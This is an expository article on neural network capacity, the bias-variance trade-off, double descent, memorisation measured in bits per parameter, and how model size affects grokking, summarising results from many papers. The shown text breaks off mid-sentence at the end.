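# Model capacity, underfitting and generalisation near the smallest network that performs adequately

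## What capacity, underfitting and generalisation mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means choosing those numbers. An algorithm called an optimiser repeatedly runs the network on a collection of examples with known answers, the training set, and changes each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. The training error is the error that remains on those examples. The test error is the error on examples of the same kind that were not used in training, and generalisation means performance on such examples. A low training error is of little use in itself, since a lookup table of the training examples would have none.

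The classical advice from statistics is to make a model just large enough to capture the pattern in the data. Deep learning has mostly moved towards networks with more parameters than training examples, and these often do better on new data than smaller ones. Much of the disagreement is about what happens near two network sizes, the smallest that does its task well and the smallest that can fit every training example, including any mistakes in the data.

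A network that is too small or trained too briefly underfits. It fails to capture the pattern even in the training data, so training and test error both stay high. An overfitted network has a low training error but a much higher test error, because it has fitted chance features of the training data along with the pattern. A network memorises when it stores facts about individual training examples that do not help with new ones.

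### Capacity belongs to the whole training procedure

Capacity is how much a network can fit or store. The obvious measure is the parameter count, which is exact for some models. For example, a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n points with distinct inputs. For neural networks, the count is only a rough proxy, because the optimiser may never find parameters that fit the data, even if they exist.

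Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, therefore defined capacity for the training procedure as a whole. Their "effective model complexity" is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches roughly zero training error:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n random examples is at most ε

where ε is a small tolerance (they used 0.1, as a rule of thumb). The architecture enters this definition, and so do the data, the optimiser and the length of training. Training the same network for longer raises its capacity without adding a single parameter.

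Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, directly measured how many training examples a network can fit. They trained a network on a small sample and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, started again from fresh parameters on a larger one, until the network failed. They also checked that each run had settled at a minimum of the training error, so that they wouldn't mistake too little training for low capacity. Networks trained with standard optimisers usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. Convolutional networks, an architecture designed for images, were an exception. They could fit more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but far fewer images when the labels were replaced with random ones. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on small batches of data, fitted more examples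 than gradient descent on the full training set.

So knowing that a network has a million parameters and a hundred thousand training examples does not settle whether it can fit them. Many standard networks can fit their training sets, however. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) found that several successful architectures had enough effective capacity to memorise their training data, which was a problem for any theory that explained good generalisation by too little capacity to memorise.

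### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The classical case for a middling size rests on a piece of algebra, which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought to neural networks. Suppose that each answer y equals a true value g(x), which depends on the input x, plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Training on a data set D produces a predictor f_D. A different sample D would have produced a different predictor, so consider the average over all the samples one might have drawn, and write f̄(x) for the average prediction at x. The expected squared error on a new example at x is then

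E[(y − f_D(x))²] = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction over training samples is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction at x varies from one training sample to another. The last is the noise in the new answer, which no predictor can remove. The identity follows from adding and subtracting f̄(x) inside the square and expanding. The cross terms vanish because the deviations of f_D from its own average cancel out and the noise in a new example is independent of the training set.

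Two extreme predictors show the trade-off between bias and variance. One ignores the data and always returns the same function, so its variance is zero and its bias depends on how far that function is from the true one. The other passes through every data point, so at those points it has no bias, but its variance equals that of the noise. Geman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to neural networks. A network with one hidden unit can express so few functions that it will probably be biased, while one with a great many hidden units will fit every data point but risks high variance.

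Together, these two tendencies produce a U-shaped curve when test error is plotted against model size. The error falls as bias shrinks, then rises once the growth in variance outweighs the reduction in bias. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) calls the bottom of the U the "sweet spot" and quotes a standard textbook's corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

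The bias-variance identity holds for any predictor under squared error, but the U-shaped test error curve also requires variance to keep growing with model size, which is an empirical matter. Geman and colleagues saw the trade-off in their experiments on artificial data but reported a more complicated picture on handwritten numerals. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that researchers have to measure bias and variance separately, since test error can fall while variance is still rising. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) solves a simplified network analytically and finds that bias and variance both fall as the model grows beyond the size at which it can fit all the training data.

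### Eleven points from a quadratic

A small example shows the difference between the two sizes. The curve y = x + x² is measured at eleven equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1, with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 on each measurement. Polynomials of increasing degree are then fitted by least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. The average error over all possible draws of the noise has an exact formula, so no simulation is needed. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and its variance, averaged over the eleven inputs, is σ²(d + 1)/11, with σ² = 0.09. The bias is zero from degree 2 upwards.

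| Degree | Training error | Error against the true curve, at the eleven inputs | Error against the true curve, at the new input x = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 0.082 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.090 | 8.5 |

A straight line underfits, and every error in the table is high. A degree 2 polynomial captures the pattern, and both errors against the true curve are at their lowest. Training error keeps falling as the degree increases and reaches zero at degree 10, where the polynomial has eleven coefficients to fit eleven points.

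The last two columns part company near that point. At the inputs used for training, the damage from extra capacity has a ceiling: a curve that hits every noisy point is wrong there by exactly the noise, and no more. Between the points there is no such ceiling. The degree-10 curve has to swing hard to get through all eleven measurements, and at x = −0.9, halfway between the first two inputs, its expected squared error is more than two hundred times that of the quadratic. (The swings are worst near the ends of the range. At x = −0.1 the same curve has an error of only 0.07.)

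*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) uses this difference to argue that the classical curve and the newer findings do not contradict each other, because they describe different quantities. Error at the training inputs follows the textbook U and then stays flat however large the model becomes, since every exact fit agrees at those inputs. Only error at new inputs can rise sharply at the threshold and then fall again.

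### Two meanings of "just enough"

In this example, degree 2 is the smallest sufficient size, meaning the size of the smallest model that reaches a stated level of test performance on the task. Degree 10 is the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example, including any with wrong answers. "Just enough capacity" can describe either size, but test error is at or near a low at the smallest sufficient size and at or near a peak at the interpolation threshold. Readers therefore need to know which size is meant when they see a claim that "barely sufficient" networks generalise well or badly.

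The two sizes also change for different reasons. With 101 measurements of the same curve, degree 2 would still suffice, but the threshold would rise to degree 100. The threshold also depends on label noise, which means training labels that are wrong or random. Nakkiran and colleagues create it by giving each example, with some fixed probability, a randomly chosen wrong label. Noisy labels take more capacity to fit than correct ones, so adding them moves the interpolation threshold towards larger networks without changing the underlying task.

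The gap can be narrower in real networks than it is for the quadratic. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They separately estimated how many parameters a network would need to memorise the same number of random labels. For several of the data sets, the smallest networks to score almost perfectly on both training and test examples were only slightly smaller than that estimate. The two sizes are still different, but an experiment that varies size in coarse steps could easily fail to distinguish them.

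### Past the threshold

At degree 10, only one polynomial fits the data exactly. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) note in *The Double Descent and Runge Phenomena in Overparametrized Polynomial Interpolation* that exactly one polynomial of degree n passes through n + 1 distinct points, and that error on new data tends to be worst where the exact fit is unique. At higher degrees, infinitely many polynomials fit the data perfectly, and the result depends on the rule that picks one.

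A common rule chooses the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. *Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) applied this rule to polynomials of degree 1 to 50, fitted to twenty noisy points from the curve sin(5x). Degree 1 underfitted, and the classical optimum was about degree 5. The test error peaked sharply near degree 20, the interpolation threshold, where the number of coefficients matches the number of points. It fell again beyond about degree 30. This pattern, in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the model grows, is called double descent. Researchers have found it in neural networks too, most clearly when the labels are noisy.

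A second descent brings the error below the peak, but not necessarily below the first low. Polson and Sokolov remark that one could skip the search for the degree-5 model, over-parametrise, and "get a good model for free", but they compare degree 50 with the threshold, not with degree 5. Wein and Wojtowytsch built their polynomials from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of building blocks, and applied the same smallest-squares rule. As the degree grows with the data held fixed, their fitted curve tends to zero almost everywhere between the points. The error comes down from any peak, but it settles at a level that a flat line through the average of the data would usually beat. They also prove that the high-degree fit stays close to the truth with different building blocks, a different rule and a suitably restricted kind of target curve.

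Rules of this sort are a form of regularisation, which covers anything in training that favours simpler solutions. In neural networks the main example is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Regularisation is another reason why size alone does not determine the test error. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the order of each coefficient. On three problems of differing complexity, and at every amount of training data he tried, the penalised polynomial matched or beat the better of the other two. It was as flexible as any polynomial of degree 15, but it used the higher-order terms only when they were needed to fit the data.

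Training time also complicates comparisons between network sizes. Some networks fit their training data early and generalise only much later, a pattern known as grokking. Suppose a small network reaches 99% test accuracy after 100 passes through the data, and a large one does so after 1,000. After 500 passes the small network would look far better, but only because it generalised sooner, since both end at the same accuracy. To show that the small network generalises better than the large one, an experimenter would have to train both until their test error stops improving and find that the small network's error is lower.

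## How much a network can store, measured in bits

The number of examples a network can fit is an awkward measure of its capacity, because some examples contain more information than others. A label that is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A label drawn evenly from a thousand classes carries about ten bits. Measuring in bits puts such datasets on a common scale. If the number of bits a network can store per parameter is known, one can also estimate how large a network must be to memorise a whole training set.

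### Measuring with random data

A network can get a training example right by storing it or by working it out from a pattern, so the number of ordinary examples it fits reflects both. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that how many more examples a network can fit with correct labels than with wrong ones predicts how well it generalises. Random data have no pattern to find, so a network can fit them only by storing them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* used random labels to test whether a network could memorise its training set, and measuring storage in bits extends this yes-or-no test to show how much the network can memorise.

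The conversion comes from information theory. If a model gives probability p to the thing that actually occurs, an efficient code built on the model needs −log₂ p bits to record it. Take N random sequences of S tokens each (tokens are the units, often word fragments, in which a language model reads text), with every token drawn evenly and independently from a vocabulary of V. Without any knowledge of the sequences, recording them takes N × S × log₂ V bits, which is the entropy of the data. With the trained network's predictions to hand, it takes fewer:

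bits memorised = N S log₂ V − L, where L = the sum of −log₂ p over every token in the data

capacity = the largest number of bits memorised at any dataset size N

Nothing in one random sequence helps to predict another, so the network can save bits only if its weights hold information about these particular sequences. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, showed this directly. Partway through training they swapped the random binary sequences for fresh ones, and accuracy fell to chance at once. (The networks then learned the new set faster than the old one. They had become better at memorising, but they knew nothing about the new data.)

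The same calculation applies to labels. With 115 equally likely labels, a network with no information about them gives the right one a probability of 1/115, so encoding that label takes 6.85 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, encoding takes one bit, and the network has memorised 5.85 bits about that example. But if the network gives the right label a probability of only 1/1000, encoding takes about 10 bits, and the example adds roughly −3 bits to the total. A network trained on far too much data can therefore have a lower total than the same network trained on less, which is why the definition takes the maximum over dataset sizes.

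### The plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, applied this measurement to GPT-style transformers trained on varying numbers of random token sequences. When the dataset was small, a network memorised nearly all of it, so the bits memorised rose in step with the bits supplied. Once the dataset was large enough, adding sequences no longer increased the total memorised. This maximum grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count.

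One estimate is that a network can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so at that rate a network with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 such sequences.

Average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit precision. Doubling the number of binary digits in each weight raised capacity by only 9%, so the limit evidently comes more from what training can do with the weights than from how precisely a computer records them.

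### Real text, and what happens when the network is full

On ordinary text, the simple subtraction no longer isolates memorisation, because a network that has learned some English saves bits on every English sentence, including sentences it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore divide the information a network stores into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, and "unintended memorization", which is information about the particular dataset. They estimate unintended memorization by counting the bits the network saves beyond those saved by a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language.

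They trained hundreds of networks, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. As the amount of text grew, the networks memorised until their capacity was full. After that, unintended memorisation fell and the networks began to generalise. The more data a network of a given size has seen, the harder it is to tell whether a particular passage was in its training set, which matters for privacy. The abstract of the first version said that grokking begins when capacity is full. The ICML 2026 version drops the word, which avoids some confusion, since grokking usually means delayed generalisation during one training run, not an effect of adding data.

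In the same work, double descent begins when the dataset, measured in bits, exceeds the network's capacity. Here the network is fixed and the dataset grows, so the network starts with spare capacity and ends up too small to fit every point. The polynomial example above went the other way, with fixed data and a growing model. A dataset beyond the network's capacity therefore corresponds to the region before the interpolation threshold on the model-size axis.

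Morris and colleagues suggest that test error improves there because a full network can no longer store each example separately. It has to share information between examples, which amounts to generalising. Even if that is right, it can only explain why more data help a full network. It can't explain the second descent in test error as model size grows, because each larger network has less need to share information than the one before.

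*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for the idea, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. The smallest network was too small to memorise its 3,000 training sums. In some runs it memorised part of them but failed on new sums, then began to generalise partially as its training accuracy rose again. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because the network could not reduce its training error further by memorising and could improve only by learning a rule.

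But networks also generalise when they have more capacity than they need to memorise the training data. A larger network in the same experiments memorised all 3,000 sums and later reached near-perfect accuracy on new ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for solutions with smaller weights. Song and Ye found that small transformers learning modular division generalised without delay even when their estimated capacity was well above the size of the data in bits. They attribute this to the relative speeds of memorising and generalising. Their capacity estimate is, if anything, too low, so the transformers probably had even more spare capacity than it suggests.

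A shortage of capacity also does not guarantee that a network will find the pattern. When Huang and colleagues mixed the addition task with a pure memorisation task, the extra demand for storage kept validation accuracy on addition near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test. They looked for the narrowest transformer that could memorise a set of facts. Some datasets were partly redundant (if A was a sibling of B, B was also a sibling of A). When they tuned the training settings thoroughly, the redundant data needed a narrower network than the random data once there were 360 facts or more. When they tuned only the learning rate (the size of each update) and the batch size, both kinds of data needed the same width, so those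 networks reached capacity without exploiting the redundancy. A network at capacity may therefore share information between examples or fail to fit them, depending partly on the training procedure.

### Why other estimates differ

Published figures for storage range from about half a bit to about six bits per parameter. Much of the spread comes from what the experimenters counted and how they trained their networks.

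Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information networks store. They generated biographies of up to ten million fictitious people, with about 47.6 bits of facts per person, such as birth date, birth city and university, not counting the name. To estimate how much a network had stored, they added up its errors only on the words that carried those facts. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, across sizes from one million to half a billion parameters. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

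Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter may come from what is counted. Every token in a random sequence counts towards the total, but a network trained on the biographies must also learn to read and write the sentences, and the capacity it uses for their wording isn't counted. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a slightly lower peak capacity when each person had a single fixed biography, and they suggest that those networks wasted capacity on sentence structure. Irrelevant text had a much larger effect. With seven irrelevant tokens for every useful one, and 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two.

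Architecture made surprisingly little difference to capacity, at least after long training. At 1,000 exposures, even transformers without their feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, came close to 2 bits per parameter. At 100 exposures the differences widened, and the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li traced this to a type of layer that is harder to train. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) found between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 on average, in recurrent networks, an older family that processes a sequence one step at a time. The tasks were different, so this is weak evidence that recurrent networks store more than transformers.

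The low figures come from training conditions that make memorising hard. Song and Ye obtained 0.785 bits per parameter from transformers with roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, trained to assign one of 115 random labels to each random four-token input. They used strong weight decay and dropout, which switches off part of the network at random during training. Both discourage memorisation. Song and Ye used these settings because they wanted to know the capacity of networks trained exactly as in their arithmetic experiments, so the result does not describe small transformers in general.

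Nguyen and colleagues found that one-layer transformers stored about 0.5 bits per parameter and twelve-layer ones about 1. Some of their 100,000 random sequences appeared far more often than others. The frequencies and the length of training imply that the rarest appeared only about forty times in the longer runs, and the training error was still falling slowly at the end. They also counted a sequence as fully memorised once the network predicted 90% of its bits correctly, and gave no credit for sequences below that threshold, so the total could be too high or too low.

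Storage per parameter also depends on which parameters are counted. Basareh and colleagues trained networks on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and gave every entity its own row in an embedding table, the part of a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest network that memorised it had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. Storing everything in those parameters would take about 150 bits each, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold, so much of the information must have been in the table. Counting all of the roughly 320,000 parameters gives about 2.2 bits each. Including the table explains how the same experiments could find that the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, while storage per parameter levels off at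 a little over 2 bits.

| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* | Information about various tasks, in recurrent networks | 3 to 6 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, six largest datasets, all parameters counted | 2.04 to 2.19 |
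| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in synthetic biographies | about 2 (1,000 exposures), about 1 (100 exposures) |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, with dropout and strong weight decay | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

Apart from the rough count by Nguyen and colleagues, these figures are best read as lower bounds on what the architectures can hold. Each is an amount that some training run stored, and a better run might store more. The experimenters also tried only a limited number of dataset sizes, so they may have missed the true maximum. Basareh and colleagues raise a further concern about the 3.6-bit estimate. With a fixed batch size and a fixed number of training steps, a network trains on each example less often as the dataset grows, so some of the flattening could come from too little training on each example rather than from a full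 network.

A network cannot store more bits than its parameters contain. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained networks to 8 bits and lost almost none of the stored facts, so those networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the theoretical maximum. Rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### From a labelled dataset to a parameter count

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, the dimensions of the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark, and someone replaces all the labels with random ones. Each label then carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the whole set carries

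K = 50,000 × 3.32 ≈ 166,000 bits

Dividing the number of bits to be stored, K, by the number of bits each parameter can store, C, gives the approximate number of parameters a network would need to memorise them, P = K / C. This is about 46,000 parameters with C = 3.6, 83,000 with C = 2, and 212,000 with C = 0.785. The largest estimate is more than four times the smallest, so the value of C should come from a network and training procedure as close as possible to the ones in question.

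The estimate of 83,000 parameters also needs a margin, because a network storing the most bits it can will still get some examples wrong. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks learned a dataset almost perfectly when it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, a little below the most they could store. Using that figure raises the estimate to 92,000.

Real image networks may need many more parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would fit slightly more than one ten-class label per parameter, but the networks that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained usually fitted far fewer. Better training could reduce the number of parameters needed. The only firm minimum comes from the precision of the weights. With 16 bits per weight, a network needs at least about 10,400 parameters to be able to memorise every possible labelling of these images.

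Ordinary datasets are mostly labelled correctly, which makes them much cheaper to fit. Suppose that 20% of the 50,000 labels are wrong, each replaced by one of the other nine classes at random, and that the network has already learned to recognise the true class. It then has to store only which labels are wrong and what they say instead. That comes to

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 9 ≈ 1.36 bits per image

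or about 68,000 bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, the exceptions take up about 34,000 parameters, on top of those that the network uses to recognise the images. With 10% of the labels wrong, the exceptions would take about 20,000. These figures give a rough size for the shift in the interpolation threshold that label noise causes.

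## How model size decides whether a network memorises before it generalises

In grokking, a network memorises its training set first and generalises later. Song and Ye found that grokking in small transformers begins at a noticeably larger model size than the one at which the network's capacity, in bits, overtakes the information in the training labels. It might be expected to begin at the smaller size, because the network can already memorise its training set there. Their explanation is that memorising and generalising compete during training, and that extra parameters speed up memorising much more than generalising.

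### Three regimes on one task

Song and Ye's main task is modular division, with a prime number p as the modulus. The answer to a/b is the number that gives a when you multiply it by b and take the remainder after dividing by p. For p = 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. There are p(p − 1) such questions. They trained each network on a random half of them and tested it on the other half.

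The networks had two layers and one attention head, and their width, the number of values used to represent each token, ranged from 10 to 1,000. Song and Ye trained them for up to 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with dropout and strong weight decay. The main experiments covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs for each combination of prime and width. Each run used a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the split of the data.

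For each run, they recorded the delay in epochs between first reaching 99% training accuracy and first reaching 98% test accuracy, or zero if the run reached the test threshold first. They counted a model size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs had a delay of at least one epoch.

For p = 113, the training set has 113 × 112 / 2 = 6,328 examples. The network chooses each answer from 115 tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so a random label would carry 6.85 bits and the whole set about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for these networks, so memorising the set would take about 55,000 parameters, or a width of 38.

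Networks well below that size underfit throughout training. The first networks to succeed are only slightly smaller than the estimate. This suggests that they may have found something more compact than a memorised training set, but the margin is too small to be conclusive. Slightly larger networks provide stronger evidence, because they have spare capacity and their test accuracy still reaches its threshold no later than their training accuracy. Song and Ye call this immediate generalisation.

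As networks get wider, grokking is the last behaviour to appear. At a width of 62, or about 138,000 parameters, all ten runs showed a delay between memorising and generalising. The estimated capacity at that width was about 108,000 bits, two and a half times what is needed to store the training labels.

The delays near this boundary are tiny. At width 62, the shortest of the ten delays was two epochs. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, give an example of the more familiar long delay. They trained a small network without attention on 20% of the sums modulo 97, using the full training set for every update. It fitted the training data by step 1,000 but reached 99% test accuracy only at step 33,000. They deliberately chose a small training set because the characteristic delay disappears with more data. Song and Ye trained on half of all the questions and studied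 where a delay first appears, not why some delays are so long.

### Why the two times cross

To explain the boundary, Song and Ye measured two times for each network size. The memorisation time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels that carry as much information as the division training set. The generalisation time, T_gen, is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division itself. They averaged each over the runs that got there within the training budget, and fitted two formulas:

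T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.47 f), where f = K / (C × P)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.109)

K is the information in the training labels in bits, C is 0.785 bits per parameter and P is the parameter count. So f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels would fill if it memorised them all. Each formula accounts for about 87% of the variation in the logarithm of the measured times. For p = 113 they give:

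| Parameters | Share of capacity, f | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 0.46 | 3,600 | 220 |
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 870 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |

As a network grows from 150,000 to 240,000 parameters, memorisation becomes more than eight times faster and generalisation less than twice as fast, because the two laws have different forms. Adding 1% to the parameter count shortens the generalisation time by about 1.1% at any size. It shortens the memorisation time by about 15.47 × f per cent, which is 5.7% at 150,000 parameters and 3.6% at 240,000. Extra parameters therefore speed up memorisation more than generalisation as long as f is above 1.109 / 15.47, or about 0.07. In a small network, memorisation takes much longer than generalisation, and the gap closes as the network grows.

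Why should memorisation time be exponential in f? Song and Ye suggest interference. All the examples share the same weights, so an update that fits one random label tends to disturb others. In their idealised model, each of n stored examples blocks c of the P independent directions in which the weights could move. On average, an attempted update then keeps a fraction

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P)

of its squared length. If progress is proportional to what survives, the time needed grows as e^(nc/P), which is exponential in the number of stored examples per parameter. Setting c to the number of wrong answers to each question gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4 for the ten primes, close to the fitted 15.47. Song and Ye made that comparison after they had seen the fitted value, however, and they have not measured c in a real transformer. For the generalisation law they have no equivalent, since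 their simplified models do not reproduce how strongly T_gen depends on size.

Other work supports the direction of the memorisation law. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that larger language models memorise their training data faster in every setting tested. Song and Ye also cite *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), where extra capacity helped networks fit noisy data faster, and did so more than for real data.

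### How well the crossing predicts grokking

If this account is right, consistent grokking should begin at about the size where the two times are equal. Song and Ye located that crossing for each of the ten primes, using the measured times rather than the fitted formulas. Ranking the primes by crossing size gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a Spearman correlation of 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match). But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing, and Song and Ye have no explanation for the gap.

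Both sizes increase with the prime, so some correlation between them is expected. However, adding the crossing improved predictions based on the prime alone and those based on the size needed to memorise the training set, whereas adding the prime to the crossing brought no detectable gain. Capacity alone falls short because, from p = 97 to p = 139, the information in the training labels grows by a factor of 2.2 while the size at which grokking begins roughly triples.

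Some caution is warranted because Song and Ye used only ten primes and assessed the predictors on the same data they had fitted them to. The generalisation time and the delay also come from the same test accuracy curve, read at 99% and 98%, so the crossing is not an independent forecast.

They measured training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, and test accuracy afterwards with dropout off. When they scored the random-label runs with dropout off, memorisation times were two to fourteen times shorter. Some of the delays they recorded as zero may therefore have been short periods in which the network had fitted its training set but not yet generalised.

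Song and Ye tested the prediction in other set-ups, with mixed results. When they varied the training fraction, the rank correlation was 0.982 over 14 cases. On modular addition and multiplication, ranking the primes by the crossing still gave nearly the right order, but grokking began about 60% below the crossing. When they varied the weight decay, the correlation was 0.81, and the crossing did not detectably improve a prediction based on the prime and the weight decay. When they varied the depth of the network, they could find both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases.

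### A predicted limit near p = 168

The fitted laws also imply that grokking should disappear for large enough primes. A larger prime means more examples, so random labels of equal information take longer to memorise, while learning the rule takes no longer. Adding parameters speeds up memorisation more than generalisation only until f drops to about 0.07, after which the reverse is true. If memorisation is still slower at that point, it is slower at every network size. The laws predict that this happens for primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), with the two speeds closest at about 1.8 million parameters.

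Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. The range of sizes that grokked consistently did shrink, and at 193, 197 and 199 no size they tried had a delay in all ten runs. But there were five exceptions beyond the limit, three sizes at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. They also measured the two times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, and the curves still crossed at every one, contrary to the fitted laws. The limit depends on extrapolating those laws to values of f well below the range used to fit them, so the trend is more trustworthy than the limit's exact value.

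Requiring a delay in all ten runs also makes the disappearance look sharper than it was. At p = 197, one width had a delay in eight of its ten runs. In a separate set of experiments with five seeds instead of ten, however, every run had a delay at one size, about 3.3 million parameters.

Those five-seed experiments test the idea more cleanly. A smaller training set takes less time to memorise, so grokking should begin in smaller networks. At p = 197, the size at which grokking began fell from 3.3 million parameters when training used half of the questions to about 760,000 with 40%, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%.

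### Earlier accounts of the competition

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) had already described training as a competition between three kinds of pattern learned at different speeds: quick heuristics that generalise, slightly slower patterns that overfit, and slow patterns that generalise well and eventually dominate. In modular division, one quick heuristic is that zero divided by anything is zero. In this model, grokking occurs when the heuristics are of little use, and double descent occurs over the course of training when they work well.

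Davies and colleagues also proposed that model size acts much like training time. To test this, they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. Networks above a certain width could fit the training set, but only wider ones generalised, a pattern they named model-wise grokking. This seems to contradict Song and Ye, whose smallest successful networks generalised at once. Weaker regularisation probably explains the difference. Davies and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00001, compared with 1.0 in Song and Ye's main experiments, so little pushed their smaller networks away from a memorised solution.

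Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why the slow solution wins at all. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers, and call a circuit efficient if it gives confident correct answers with small weights. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

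where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a network fits its training set, it can lower this total further by shifting from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it adds, while a generalising circuit handles new examples at no extra cost. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, above which generalising is more efficient.

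Varma and colleagues confirmed a surprising prediction of this theory by training a network on every sum modulo 113, so that it generalised perfectly, and then continuing to train it on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and the strength of the weight decay did not change that size. They call this ungrokking. The theory's main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that grokking can also occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

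Efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, but not which it learns first. In a toy simulation, Varma and colleagues set the memorising and generalising circuits to develop at equal speed, and test loss fell together with training loss, with no grokking. The immediate generalisation that Song and Ye found is much the same situation in real networks, and they show how the two speeds depend on model size.

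Huang and colleagues extended the efficiency account to model size. On addition modulo 113, they found that larger networks have a lower critical dataset size. A transformer of width 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Larger networks can also memorise more, so with little data, some mid-sized networks are large enough to memorise every example but too small for training to favour the general rule. With 2,600 examples, networks between widths 24 and 40 scored zero on new sums, although some smaller ones did better. With 3,000 examples, test accuracy only dipped, at widths 28 to 36. With 4,000 or 5,000, it rose steadily with size.

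A network just large enough to memorise its data can be among the worst at generalising or can generalise straight away, depending on how much data there is. Huang and colleagues' 2,600 examples are about 20% of all possible sums, whereas Song and Ye trained on half of all possible questions. The results agree where the conditions are closest, because with 4,000 or 5,000 examples Huang and colleagues also found networks that reached perfect training and test accuracy without memorising everything first.

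More recent work disputes how much size matters. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits the time until a network generalises as

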